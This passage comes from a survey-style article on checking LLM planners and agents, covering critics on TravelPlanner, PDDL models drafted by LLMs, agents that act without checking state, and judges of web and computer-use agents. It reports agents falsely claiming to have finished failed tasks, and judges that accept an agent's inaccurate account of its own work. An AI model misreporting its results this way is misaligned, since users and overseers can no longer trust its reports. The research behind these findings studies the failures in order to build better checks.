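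*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such feedback. GPT-4o-mini planned a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach. The critics reported that the room required a longer stay and that the breakfast on day three was invalid or not in the data. They did not flag the room's location, although it was called "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute" and the Pratt Institute is in New York. The database evidently lists the room in Myrtle Beach, and the critics have no information beyond the database.

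### Pass rates with and without critics

The first study used 180 requests and put the relevant database entries in the prompt, so the model did not have to search for them. With critics, GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0% to 5%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's pass rate was lower with only some of the critics, at 2.8% with the common-sense critics, 1.6% with those for the traveller's wishes and 1.1% with the format critic.

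The second study added three tasks from another benchmark, Natural Plan. In trip planning, the model has to order visits to three to ten cities so that direct flights connect them. In meeting planning, it has to meet as many friends as possible, each at a certain place and time. In calendar scheduling, it has to find a slot when everyone is free. Each cell gives the success rate for a single answer, followed by the rate after up to ten rounds with critics.

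| Task | Requests | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 1,600 | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 1,000 | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 1,000 | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The travel figures come from 2024 models and are now out of date. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 90% of 50 TravelPlanner requests with feedback from the checks. The set-up differs too much for an exact comparison, but a strong model can now satisfy the 13 rules most of the time.

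In both 2024 studies, the critics came from the benchmarks' own scoring rules. On TravelPlanner, any plan that all the critics accept therefore passes the benchmark. The pass rate measures how often the loop found a plan the critics accept, but not whether a traveler could carry out that plan.

### Changing the feedback

Gundawar and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback for GPT-4o-mini on calendar scheduling. Telling the model only that its proposed time didn't work was consistently worse than listing every conflict. Giving just the first conflict was about as good as giving them all. Showing the model up to about ten of its earlier failed schedules also helped, but adding the critics' comments on them made little difference.

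Asking the model for several schedules in each round, instead of one, had a larger effect, raising the success rate after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%. The model has to generate many more answers this way, because the system follows up each rejected schedule separately.

On TravelPlanner, the researchers tried removing options that the critics had already ruled out. A room with a seven-night minimum can't be part of a five-night stay, so deleting it from the prompt rules out no valid plan. Removing these options raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 21% to 36%, but GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed.

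### Why many requests still end without a plan

Every TravelPlanner request has at least one solution, because people wrote a valid plan for each. Even so, GPT-4o with critics failed on three quarters of them. One reason is simply the number of conditions. In the first study, GPT-4-Turbo's unaided plans passed 84.9% of the individual common-sense checks. If the checks were independent, a plan would pass all eight with probability

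0.849⁸ ≈ 27%,

and the actual figure was 25.6%. Only 4.4% of the plans also met all the traveller's wishes.

Repairing one fault can also cause another. A cheaper room may have a longer minimum stay, and a different city needs different flights. Budgets are often tight because Xie and colleagues based each one on the cost of a human-written plan.

The loop also depends on the model eventually producing a good plan. On the 200 trip-planning tasks with ten cities, GPT-4o-mini solved none, with or without critics, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight without critics and 15 with them. A model can fail even when it understands the request. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, the small model Qwen3-4B identified all the traveller's requirements in 84% of cases, almost as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 86%, but only 16% of Qwen3-4B's final plans passed.

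### A trip that passes every check

Suppose the planner revises the Myrtle Beach trip. On the first day, the traveller visits a museum and has lunch and dinner in Washington, then takes a flight that lands at 22:40. The room costs $140 a night, and the host hands over the key in person until 21:00. (These details are invented.) The critics check the plan as follows:

| Check | In the plan | Result |
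|---|---|---|
| Everything in the database, nothing missing | Two flights, a room, seven meals, three attractions | Pass |
| Right city each day, sensible route | Washington, Myrtle Beach, Washington | Pass |
| No repeated restaurants or attractions | All different | Pass |
| No conflicting transport | Flights both ways | Pass |
| Minimum stay | Two nights booked, two required | Pass |
| Budget of $1,400 | Flights $250, room $280, meals $175: $705 in total | Pass |
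| Room type, house rules, cuisine, transport | No wishes stated | Pass |
| Check-in hours | Arrival after 22:40, keys until 21:00 | No such check |

A plan can pass the verifier and still send the traveller to a place that is closed. Another round of planning would not help, because the verifier has no objection to send back. Adding a critic that checks hours would take more than a few lines of code, because the records don't include them. In the prompts that Gundawar and colleagues published, room records give the price, room type, house rules, minimum stay, maximum occupancy, rating and city, but no check-in hours, and restaurant and attraction records give no opening hours.

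Let *R* be the written rules and *U* the conditions that matter but that nobody has written down. If the written rules are correct and cover everything else, then

P(success | accepted) = P(all conditions in U hold | accepted).

If five unwritten conditions each hold in 95% of accepted plans, independently of one another, then all five hold in only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of those plans. Almost a quarter of the accepted plans fail, even though the verifier applied its rules correctly. Feedback from the verifier may also make failures more common. If cheap rooms tend to have short check-in hours, for example, rejecting plans that are over budget pushes the planner towards those rooms.

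Using real data can also reduce the number of rules that can be checked. *ATLAS* (2025) describes a version of TravelPlanner that uses live web search instead of the database. This version leaves out the checks on room type and house rules because searches don't usually return that information.

The checks in the scheduling study were also flawed. In meeting planning, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible, but the only critic besides the format check tests whether each meeting is feasible, so a plan to meet one friend when three were available could pass. In calendar scheduling, the original scoring program was too strict. It accepted only one answer per problem, although some problems had several, so Gundawar and colleagues rewrote it.

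### Domain models drafted by a language model

In the travel studies, the benchmark's creators had already written the rules. The researchers also asked GPT-4-Turbo to write the critics, and its code needed only small corrections, such as to how it called a function. They knew this because they could compare the code with working critics, which a team starting on a new task doesn't have.

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) measured how many errors such drafts contain. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo to write PDDL for 41 actions, one at a time, from short descriptions. Each model kept a list of the facts it had defined, such as "the robot is holding the object", and then went through all the actions again with the full list. Graduate students who knew PDDL marked the errors:

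| Domain | Actions | Errors, GPT-4 | Errors, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 53 | more than 218 |
| Logistics | 6 | 2 | 38 |
| Changing tyres | 13 | 4 | more than 94 |

A few of these were harmless, such as a redundant precondition. But only three of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax mistakes, which a validator can find automatically. The other 56 were about how the world works. For example, GPT-4's rule for picking up an object ignored anything stacked on top of it. It also left out that the robot can no longer pick up food it has mashed.

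People described each of the 56 errors in plain language, and GPT-4 corrected them all after 59 messages. With the corrected rules, Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of 27 household tasks and all 21 logistics tasks. Its few failures came from mistakes in translating the goal into PDDL. When GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, with feedback from VAL based on the same rules, it solved 48% of the household tasks and 33% of the logistics tasks, and it often repeated the same faulty plan.

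GPT-4 did do better on conditions missing from the domain model. Some instructions specified an order, such as bringing a fork before a plate, that the domain model could not express. GPT-4's plans always followed that order, even when they were otherwise invalid. Fast Downward sometimes left a knife on top of the toaster, which no rule prohibited and which GPT-4 rarely did. A language model can account for a condition that nobody has written down, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

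### Search code that passes its tests

A language model can also write the rules as ordinary program code. At ICAPS 2026, a conference on automated planning, Cao, Katz and colleagues presented *Automating Thought of Search*, in which the model writes two Python functions. The successor function lists every state that is one move away, and the goal test recognises a finished state. A standard search algorithm then uses both to solve any problem of that type, without calling the model again. For a state *s*, the successor function is

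sound if succ(s) ⊆ legal moves from s, and complete if succ(s) ⊇ legal moves from s.

An unsound function allows impossible moves, and an incomplete one may miss the solution.

People supply the tests. For example, in the Game of 24, the goal-test function must accept [24] and reject [24, 1]. Given [6, 6, 6, 6], the successor function must produce [6, 6, 12], among other states. A third test checks every move during a trial search. In this game, each move must leave one fewer number. When a test fails, the software prompts the model with the failed example to correct the function.

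With all three kinds of test, GPT-4o's code solved every evaluation problem in four of five domains, in all five trials. In the fifth domain, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it solved 93% on average. This took between two and six model calls per domain on average, about as many as when an expert gave the feedback. The problems were small or medium-sized, so that slow search would not hide errors in the code.

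Some of the faulty drafts show what tests can miss. In Blocksworld, three models left out the rule that the hand must be empty before it lifts a block off another. In their code, the new block replaced the one already held, which disappeared. In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B wrote code that let the player and the stones move onto occupied squares. That code passed without the third kind of test, but it then solved none of the evaluation problems correctly. Checking that no two objects share a square would have caught the error at once. Cao and colleagues warn that code can pass every test and still be unsound or incomplete.

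### How often model-written PDDL is wrong

On *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating text into PDDL, 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations appeared valid, but only 24.8% were correct.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, repeated the comparison with newer models. The models received the domain model and had to write the rest, namely the objects, the starting state and the goal. The system accepted a file if it was valid PDDL that fitted the domain, a planner could solve it, VAL approved the plan and a language-model critic judged the file faithful to the text. The model had up to three attempts. Afterwards, the researchers compared the last version with a reference file. These are the results with one example in the prompt and up to 60 tasks per set:

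| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Same meaning as reference | Time and quantities: accepted | Same content as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58% | 42% | 73% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |

On Planetarium's three simple domains, the problem of 2024 has almost disappeared. The last column uses a stricter standard, under which the file must contain exactly the same facts, numbers and goal as the reference, apart from the names of objects. A correct file can fail this test. Without an example in the prompt, Opus 4.7 matched the content of only 77% of the Planetarium references, yet every file had the right meaning. The true error rate for tasks with time and quantities is therefore unknown. Rosa and colleagues found mistakes in such tasks, including missing starting values and the wrong quantity to minimise.

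They also tested the critic by checking 24 files by hand. It had accepted 12, three of which did not match the text, and rejected 12, eight of which matched it. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.55, close to chance, though the sample is small.

Running the plans is a more direct test. Laule and Hauswirth had language models write the whole PDDL description, including the rules, and then ran the resulting plans in a simulator with its own rules. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, 95 of 106 tasks had a working plan. Nine more had plans that followed the model's rules but failed in the simulator, and two had no plan. With the smaller Gemma 4, 65 plans worked and 31 failed in the simulator. One or two of DeepSeek's nine failures may be due to translation errors, because a language model also translated the plans into the simulator's commands.

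One of the test domains involves moving coloured rings between pegs. The models' PDDL often omitted the rule that a ring cannot move while another lies on top of it. A second language-model agent, which compared each plan with the original description, could catch the omission. This agent did not see the PDDL, so it was less likely to repeat mistakes in it. Without the agent, DeepSeek's success rate with the rings fell from 93% to 40%.

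### Rules that are too strict or too loose

Automatic checks are better at finding rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery problem that leaves out a road. The truck cannot move, so the planner reports no solution, and the model can add the missing connection. If the description instead leaves out a precondition, the planner finds a solution more easily than it should, and nothing prompts anyone to look for an error.

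*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) tests a new set of rules by exchanging plans between it and a correct set. The new rules are too strict if they reject plans made under the correct rules, and too loose if they allow plans that the correct rules reject. This test requires a correct set of rules, which exists for a benchmark but not for a new task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out the same difficulty for formal rules in general.

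Without a reference, a team can collect plans that should work and plans that should fail, and adjust the rules until they give the right result for each. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) compared two ways of repairing 12 domain models with planted errors, taken from an existing benchmark. A conventional algorithm satisfied all the test plans by design, but its repairs often differed from the original rules, giving an F1 of 0.49. The best language model, GLM 5.2, could use the meaning of the names and reached 0.87, but its repaired rules gave the right result for only 82% of the test plans. The best model reached 92% when the prompt included those plans, so a model's repairs need checking too.

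### One error, every plan

Suppose a household robot has 1,000 tasks, and 50 of them involve an object with something on top. If the rule for picking things up ignores stacked objects, the robot can fail all 50. Trying again won't help, and neither will a second verifier with the same rules, because it will make the same errors as the first. A planner that instead makes random mistakes in 5% of its plans will also fail about 50 times, but a second attempt will usually succeed.

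The same repetition makes it worthwhile to correct the rules. Guan and colleagues argue that people should correct the domain model once instead of inspecting every plan, and their 59 messages fixed the rules for every later plan that used them. A language model can translate each rule into ordinary language for people who don't know PDDL. Someone familiar with the task then has to look for anything the rules leave out, which is harder than judging the rules already written.

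The goal needs a separate check because it changes with every request. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models on goals that video-game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%. The errors came partly from ambiguous wording and partly from things the domain model could not express. A system can show the user its interpretation of an ambiguous goal before planning.

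Someone also has to compare accepted plans with the world. For the travel benchmark *TREK* (2026), ten researchers and five people from the travel industry rated whether a traveller could follow the reference plans as written. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5, and the team revised plans that scored poorly or caused disagreement, even though its scoring program had passed them. The panel did not rate the plans that AI agents produced. In those plans, a missing rule may go unnoticed until a traveller cannot get into the room, and the same failure will recur until someone adds the rule.

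## Agents that act step by step: checking each action against the real state

An agent can know every rule and still break one because it has lost track of the current state. For example, if a server must be empty before shutdown, an agent that has forgotten about a running job will shut it down too early. A planner that writes the whole plan in advance has to work out each intermediate state, but an agent that acts step by step can check the current state before each action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested whether agents do this. The agents rarely checked, and they did worse than planners that had no way to check.

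### Fifty tasks with hidden rules

The study, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, has ten tasks in each of five domains: stacking blocks, delivering parcels, carrying balls between rooms, assigning hospital beds and distributing traffic among servers. The models received the rules, the starting state and the goal in plain language. VAL checked every action against the PDDL files behind these descriptions, which the models never saw. Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, for instance because the destination city had no truck. The other 40 needed 2 to 63 actions.

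Each model attempted the tasks in two ways. In the first, it wrote a whole plan or declared the task unsolvable. In the second, it acted through tools, some of which only returned information, such as the current state or an action's requirements, while another carried out one action at a time. If an action's preconditions did not hold, the episode ended immediately, because such an action could be dangerous in a real hospital or data centre. A misspelt name produced only an error message.

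One of the server tasks starts with two servers, each handling one batch of traffic, and a third batch waiting. The goal is to have all three batches on the first server and the second server switched off. GPT-4o solved it in eight calls:

1. It read the task, the list of actions and the current state (three calls).
2. It removed the second server's batch and assigned it to the first server.
3. It assigned the waiting batch to the first server.
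4. It switched off the second server, which was now empty, and reported that it had finished.

If it had switched off the second server first, the episode would have ended there, because that server still had a batch to handle.

### Planning ahead beat acting step by step

The researchers tested four models with six ways of prompting for a whole plan and three agent designs, which makes 4 × 9 × 50 = 1,800 episodes. In ReAct, a common agent design, the model alternates between a written thought and a single tool call. Reflexion adds a memory of lessons from earlier malformed calls. The third design adds a critic that reviews each action before the agent takes it. These are the success rates on the 40 solvable tasks:

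| Model | Whole plan, plain prompt | Whole plan, best prompt | ReAct | Reflexion | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o did best when it reasoned in writing before giving its plan. Picking the best of six prompts somewhat overstates how well whole plans do, but even the plain prompt beat every agent design with every model. With only 40 tasks, no difference between prompts or between agent designs was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

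Acting step by step cannot be the harder version of a task. With four calls, an agent can collect everything that the whole-plan version provides. It can then write a complete plan, carry it out and report that it has finished. For a plan of *L* actions, this takes

4 + L + 1 calls.

The limit was 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest valid plan, whichever was larger. The longest task needed 68 calls, and agents were allowed 189. Every successful whole plan in the study would have fit within the limit, so the agents succeeded less often because of the way they worked.

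### Acting without looking

The instructions advised agents to check the state when unsure, but agents checked it before only 7.3% of their actions. Episodes averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 checks. In 58% of the episodes with at least one action, the agent never checked the state. Violated preconditions ended about two thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks and accounted for 84% of the failures.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues argue that checking the state would have exposed most of these errors. This does not explain why the agents did worse than planners that could not check it. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. The study did not require the agents to check the state before every action, so it does not measure how much checking would have helped. Even a model that can see the state must still compare it correctly with the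 preconditions.

The models also recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 came from whole plans for a single task, in which the robot had no usable gripper. When agents acting step by step missed that a task was impossible, about nine in ten episodes ended with a violated precondition. On solvable tasks, a model wrongly declared the task impossible in only one of 1,440 episodes.

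### Why a critic made from the same model did not help

In the critic design, a second call to the same model reviewed every proposed action and every claim to have finished, and either approved it or rejected it with a reason. Violated preconditions still ended 66% of the episodes on solvable tasks, compared with 67% for ReAct, and the critic did not improve any model's success rate. No agent with the critic recognised an impossible task.

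The critic read the same history as the agent and had no tools. If the agent had not looked at the state for several actions, both had to reconstruct it from the same record, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. The researchers did not test a critic that could inspect the state, so they have not separated the effect of missing evidence from that of using the same model.

The critic design, which reviews each action, used 1.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) as ReAct. Each rejected proposal used up a call, and 15% of the episodes on solvable tasks ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of episodes without an impossible action rose from 20% to 30%, but that measure would also count an episode in which the agent did nothing, and the model no longer solved any tasks.

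### Blocking an action before it runs

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues propose running a sound validator before every action rather than letting the model decide whether to check. The validator would apply the same precondition test as VAL, but would block a single impossible action instead of rejecting a whole plan. In the server example, it would block the attempt to switch off the second server and report that the server still had a load of one. The agent could then move the batch and try again.

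The study did not test whether agents recover after such a block. Averaged over the four models, ReAct solved 23% of the solvable tasks, and another 67% ended because of violated preconditions. Success would therefore range from 23% if the agents never recovered to about 90% if they always did. The robot planners that Shaji and colleagues tested often recovered from a refused grab, but an agent could also repeat blocked actions until it runs out of calls.

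Like the verifier in LLM-Modulo, such a validator could not show that a task is impossible. It would also allow actions that are possible but wrong. In the study's hospital domain, a patient can be discharged whenever they are in a bed, and no action can readmit them. If the goal is to have that patient in a particular bed, the validator would still allow a discharge, which makes the goal unreachable. To prevent this, it would have to check after each action whether the goal is still achievable, which is itself a planning problem.

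### Newer models

The researchers chose models without long reasoning because other researchers had designed the prompts and agents for such models. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems. Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models write much better whole plans, and newer models can also complete many long tasks in real software. In *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64.4%.

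GPT-5.4 passed an average of 88.4% of the checks for each task, so many of its failures were nearly complete and missed only a detail. Such failures are easy to overlook unless every requirement is checked.

Newer models also differ in how often they claim success after failing. Among the failed customer-service conversations that Advani examined, GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13%, and the two Claude 4.5 models did so in roughly 30% to 35%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest rate, at 79%. In its written reasoning, it tended to justify why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

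Looking at the state does not guarantee success either. In Advani's second benchmark, agents built on older models manage email, music and payments. When they falsely claimed to have finished a task, they had typically made a long series of calls that read data without changing anything.

### Judging web agents from what they saw

Websites rarely document the preconditions of every click, so most checks come after the agent has finished. A program can inspect the application's data, or a language model can judge the run from screenshots and a record of the agent's actions. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with expert judgments of 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks.

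None of the 12 language-model judges had a precision above 70%. *Precision* is the share of "success" verdicts that are right, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. For example, one rule rejected an agent that gave the correct answer, "Acadia National Park", in a full sentence.

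Precision does not directly give the share of failures that a judge accepts, because it also depends on how often agents succeed. If a share *q* of the runs succeed, and a judge has precision *P* and recognises a share *R* of the successes, then

share of failures accepted = q × R × (1 − P) / [P × (1 − q)].

The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 0.698 and a recall of 0.831. With these values, it would accept 15% of failed runs if 30% of all runs succeeded, and 36% if half did. The rules would accept 5% and 11%, respectively.

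The judges often accepted the agent's account. One agent was asked to open the product in the second row and second column of a page but opened one in the first row. Its reasoning described the product as the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another agent was asked to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge counted this as a purchase.

The rules' mistakes also changed which agent looked better. On the WebArena benchmark, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The success rates under the rules were 25.6% for GPT-4o and 29.5% for Qwen2.5-VL.

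### A stricter judge of screenshots

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, a judge that accepts far fewer failures. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence. A separate step looks for side effects, such as an extra item in the basket.

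The researchers compared it with two earlier judges on runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled the first set of 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled the second set of 106.

| Judge and model | Missed failures, first set | False alarms, first set | Missed failures, second set | False alarms, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
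| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The second set is the fairer test because the team used the first to develop the verifier. On the second set, the Universal Verifier accepted 8% of the failed runs but rejected 31% of the successful ones. The published accuracies imply that only about 18 of those 106 runs succeeded, so the 31% is five or six runs.

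Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design rather than the newer model, but the figures only partly support this. A newer model mostly made WebJudge stricter, so it missed fewer failures but raised more false alarms. The newer model helped WebVoyager's judge more clearly, raising its balanced accuracy on the second set from 0.64 to 0.77, not far below the Universal Verifier's 0.81.

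People also miss failures in long runs. After the outside annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They also disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with the verifier. Some of this disagreement concerns what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues examined 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful and, using their own guidelines, judged eight to be failures.

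### Reading the application's state

Some mistakes can be hard to see in a screenshot, such as when an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. OpenComputer uses programs that check the saved files, databases and settings directly. Their verdicts matched people's on 113 of 120 finished tasks, compared with 95 for a language model that examined screenshots and the agent's actions. Wei and colleagues do not report missed failures and false alarms separately.

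The checking programs needed repairs before they reached that level. An AI agent had written them, and the researchers tried them on 450 simple tasks. In 159 cases, a program's result differed from a language model's assessment, and in 76 of these the program was wrong. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76. After the repairs, the programs' agreement with people rose from 85% to 94%, compared with 79% for the language model.

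A program cannot check every requirement by reading the data. It can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow, for example, but may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of the benchmark because each had at least one requirement that needed a visual judgment.

Good state checks seem to err mainly by rejecting valid work. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two people reviewed the checking scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They found no failures among the runs the scripts had accepted. Among the rejected runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one reviewer found 37 that had succeeded and the other found 35. The main causes of these wrongful rejections were ambiguous instructions and valid solutions that the scripts did not allow for.

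A low score can therefore result from faults in the test as well as mistakes by the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded failures into real failures, checker errors, broken tasks and unclear cases before diagnosing what the agent did wrong.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deployed systems may lack the access privileges that benchmark checks use to read data. For example, an assistant that books a hotel room can usually see the confirmation page but not the hotel's database.

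### A judge that can look for itself

A judge that cannot read the database can still open the application and look for evidence missing from the agent's screenshots. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a small model to do this. The judge lists what must be true for the task to have succeeded and marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model then uses the mouse and keyboard to investigate the unresolved conditions, under instructions not to complete or repair the agent's work.

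The judge has to choose what to inspect and when to stop. In one task, the agent had to switch off a presentation setting that none of its screenshots showed. The trained judge named the menu that contained the setting, and the second model found it in two steps. When it wasn't told the location, the second model gave up after nine steps. If every slide in a presentation needs notes, the judge can stop at the first slide without them, since that is enough to establish failure.

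On OSWorld, the small trained judge's verdicts matched the official result 74% of the time without inspection and 82% with up to two rounds of inspection. GPT-5.4, given the same procedure but no training, also reached 82%, but used more than twice as many tokens for inspection. On phone tasks, which neither model had trained on in this study, the small judge reached 77.5% and GPT-5.4 64%.

Inspection helped less on websites, where the trained judge matched the official result only 63% of the time. Clicking through an application to inspect it can also change the state that the judge is supposed to check. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded the official result before the inspection began and allowed only one inspection of each finished run during training.

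## How the designs compare: missed failures, false alarms and cost

The designs differ in when they check, what they can catch and where their costs fall.

| Design | When it checks | What it relies on | Can catch | Cannot catch | Cost to build | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordance scores (SayCan) | Before each skill | Past attempts by the robot | Skills that are infeasible here | Later slips; good first steps that block later ones | Thousands of labelled attempts | One small network per skill |
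| Whole-sequence planning (Text2Motion) | Before the first movement | Value functions and predicted states | Steps that block later ones | Slips; errors in the predictions | As above, plus a model of each skill's effects | A search for every task |
| Asking a person (KnowNo) | Before each step | Past requests with known answers | Ambiguous requests | Slips | Labelled requests | The person's time |
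| Plan verifier (LLM-Modulo) | Before the first action | Written rules and the starting state | Impossible actions, unmet goals | Missing rules, a wrong starting state, slips | Someone to write and correct the rules | Cheap checks, extra planner calls |
| Action validator | Before each action | Written rules and the current state | Impossible actions by an agent that has lost track | Possible but harmful actions | The same rules, plus access to the state | One cheap check per action |
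| Constraint checks (DoReMi) | During the skill | Images and the planner's constraints | Dropped objects, obstacles | Anything no constraint mentions | Little or no fine-tuning | A VLM running continuously |
| Learned monitors (SAFE, FAIL-Detect, Sentinel) | During the skill | The policy's internals, its plans or the scene | Erratic movement, unfamiliar scenes, some stuck robots | Failures that look normal until the end | Dozens of runs, and new ones after a change | Under a millisecond to several seconds |
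| Success detectors and screenshot judges | After a skill or task | Images and the instruction | Visible failures | Contact or data that the images don't show | Labelled runs to measure the errors | At least one model call per verdict |
| State checks (OpenComputer) | After the task | Files, databases and settings | Missing or wrong values | Requirements that need a visual judgment | A checking program for each task | Cheap, but needs access rights |

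A general VLM needs almost no setup, but every verdict requires a model call, and the best detector in FailBench reached a mean balanced accuracy of only 0.77. People have to write a plan verifier's rules by hand, but after that each check takes almost no compute.

General VLMs tend to miss failures, while good state checks err mainly by rejecting valid work. A sound verifier misses only failures that its rules and starting state don't cover. How much an error matters depends on what the system does with the verdict.

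### Retrying until the detector accepts

The Inner Monologue calculation covered a single skill that a robot repeats until its detector reports success. In a longer task, every step has to work. Let *p* again be the probability that an attempt works, and let *s* and *r* be the shares of successes and failures that the detector recognises. The detector rejects an attempt with probability *q* = 1 − ps − (1 − p)(1 − r), so the earlier formula becomes

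P(accepted step is real) = ps / (1 − q) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − r)],

and the robot needs 1/(1 − q) attempts per step on average. For a task with ten steps, each with *p* = 0.7, the results are:

| Detector | s | r | Accepted step is real | All ten steps real | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70% | 3% | 1 |
| Even | 0.77 | 0.77 | 89% | 30% | 1.6 |
| Lenient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 85% | 19% | 1.3 |
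| Strict | 0.60 | 0.94 | 96% | 66% | 2.3 |

All three detectors have a balanced accuracy of 0.77, but the strict one finishes the task more than three times as often as the lenient one. The reason is clearer when the formula is written as odds:

odds that an accepted step is real = p/(1 − p) × s/(1 − r).

The detector multiplies the odds by s/(1 − r), which is 3.3 for the even detector, 2.4 for the lenient one and 10 for the strict one. To finish all ten steps 90% of the time, the robot would need a factor of about 40. To reach that factor, even a detector that recognised every success could miss at most 2.5% of failures.

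Making the policy more reliable may be more worthwhile than adding a detector. With *p* = 0.95 and no detector, the robot finishes 60% of ten-step tasks, twice as many as the less reliable robot with the even detector.

### When retries do harm or repeat an error

The formula assumes that a retry is harmless and that both the attempts and the detector's errors are independent. If each rejected attempt instead had a 10% chance of ruining the task, for example by knocking the mug onto the floor, the chance of finishing ten steps would fall from 30% to 16% with the even detector and from 66% to 20% with the strict one. The strict detector loses most of its advantage because it causes the most retries, many of which repeat steps that had already worked.

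Failures can also persist across retries. If the mug is out of reach, every attempt fails, and the even detector has a 23% chance of accepting each one. The chance that it accepts at least one is 54% within three attempts and 93% within ten. If a step always works in 70% of situations and never works in the other 30%, retrying until the detector accepts leaves the success rate at 70%, the same as with no detector. With a limit on retries, the planner can at least switch to a different action.

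The detector's own errors can also repeat. Suppose it is always right in 77% of situations and always wrong in the other 23%. Its average *s* and *r* are still 0.77, but in the situations where it is wrong, it rejects every success and accepts the first failure. The robot then finishes ten steps only 7% of the time.

In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an error that depends on the situation. A simulated arm had to put a cube in a tray, and a VLM judged the result from a low front camera. In some failures, the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor. The VLM accepted none of 160 such failures when the cube was above the tray's rim, but accepted 148 of 160 when it was below the rim, which can hide the gap under the cube. A robot that kept stopping at that height would keep getting the same wrong verdict.

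### Why more samples cannot remove missed failures

Software agents use a similar procedure when they generate many answers and keep one that passes a check. With at most *n* attempts, the probability of ending with a correct answer is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − r)] × (1 − qⁿ).

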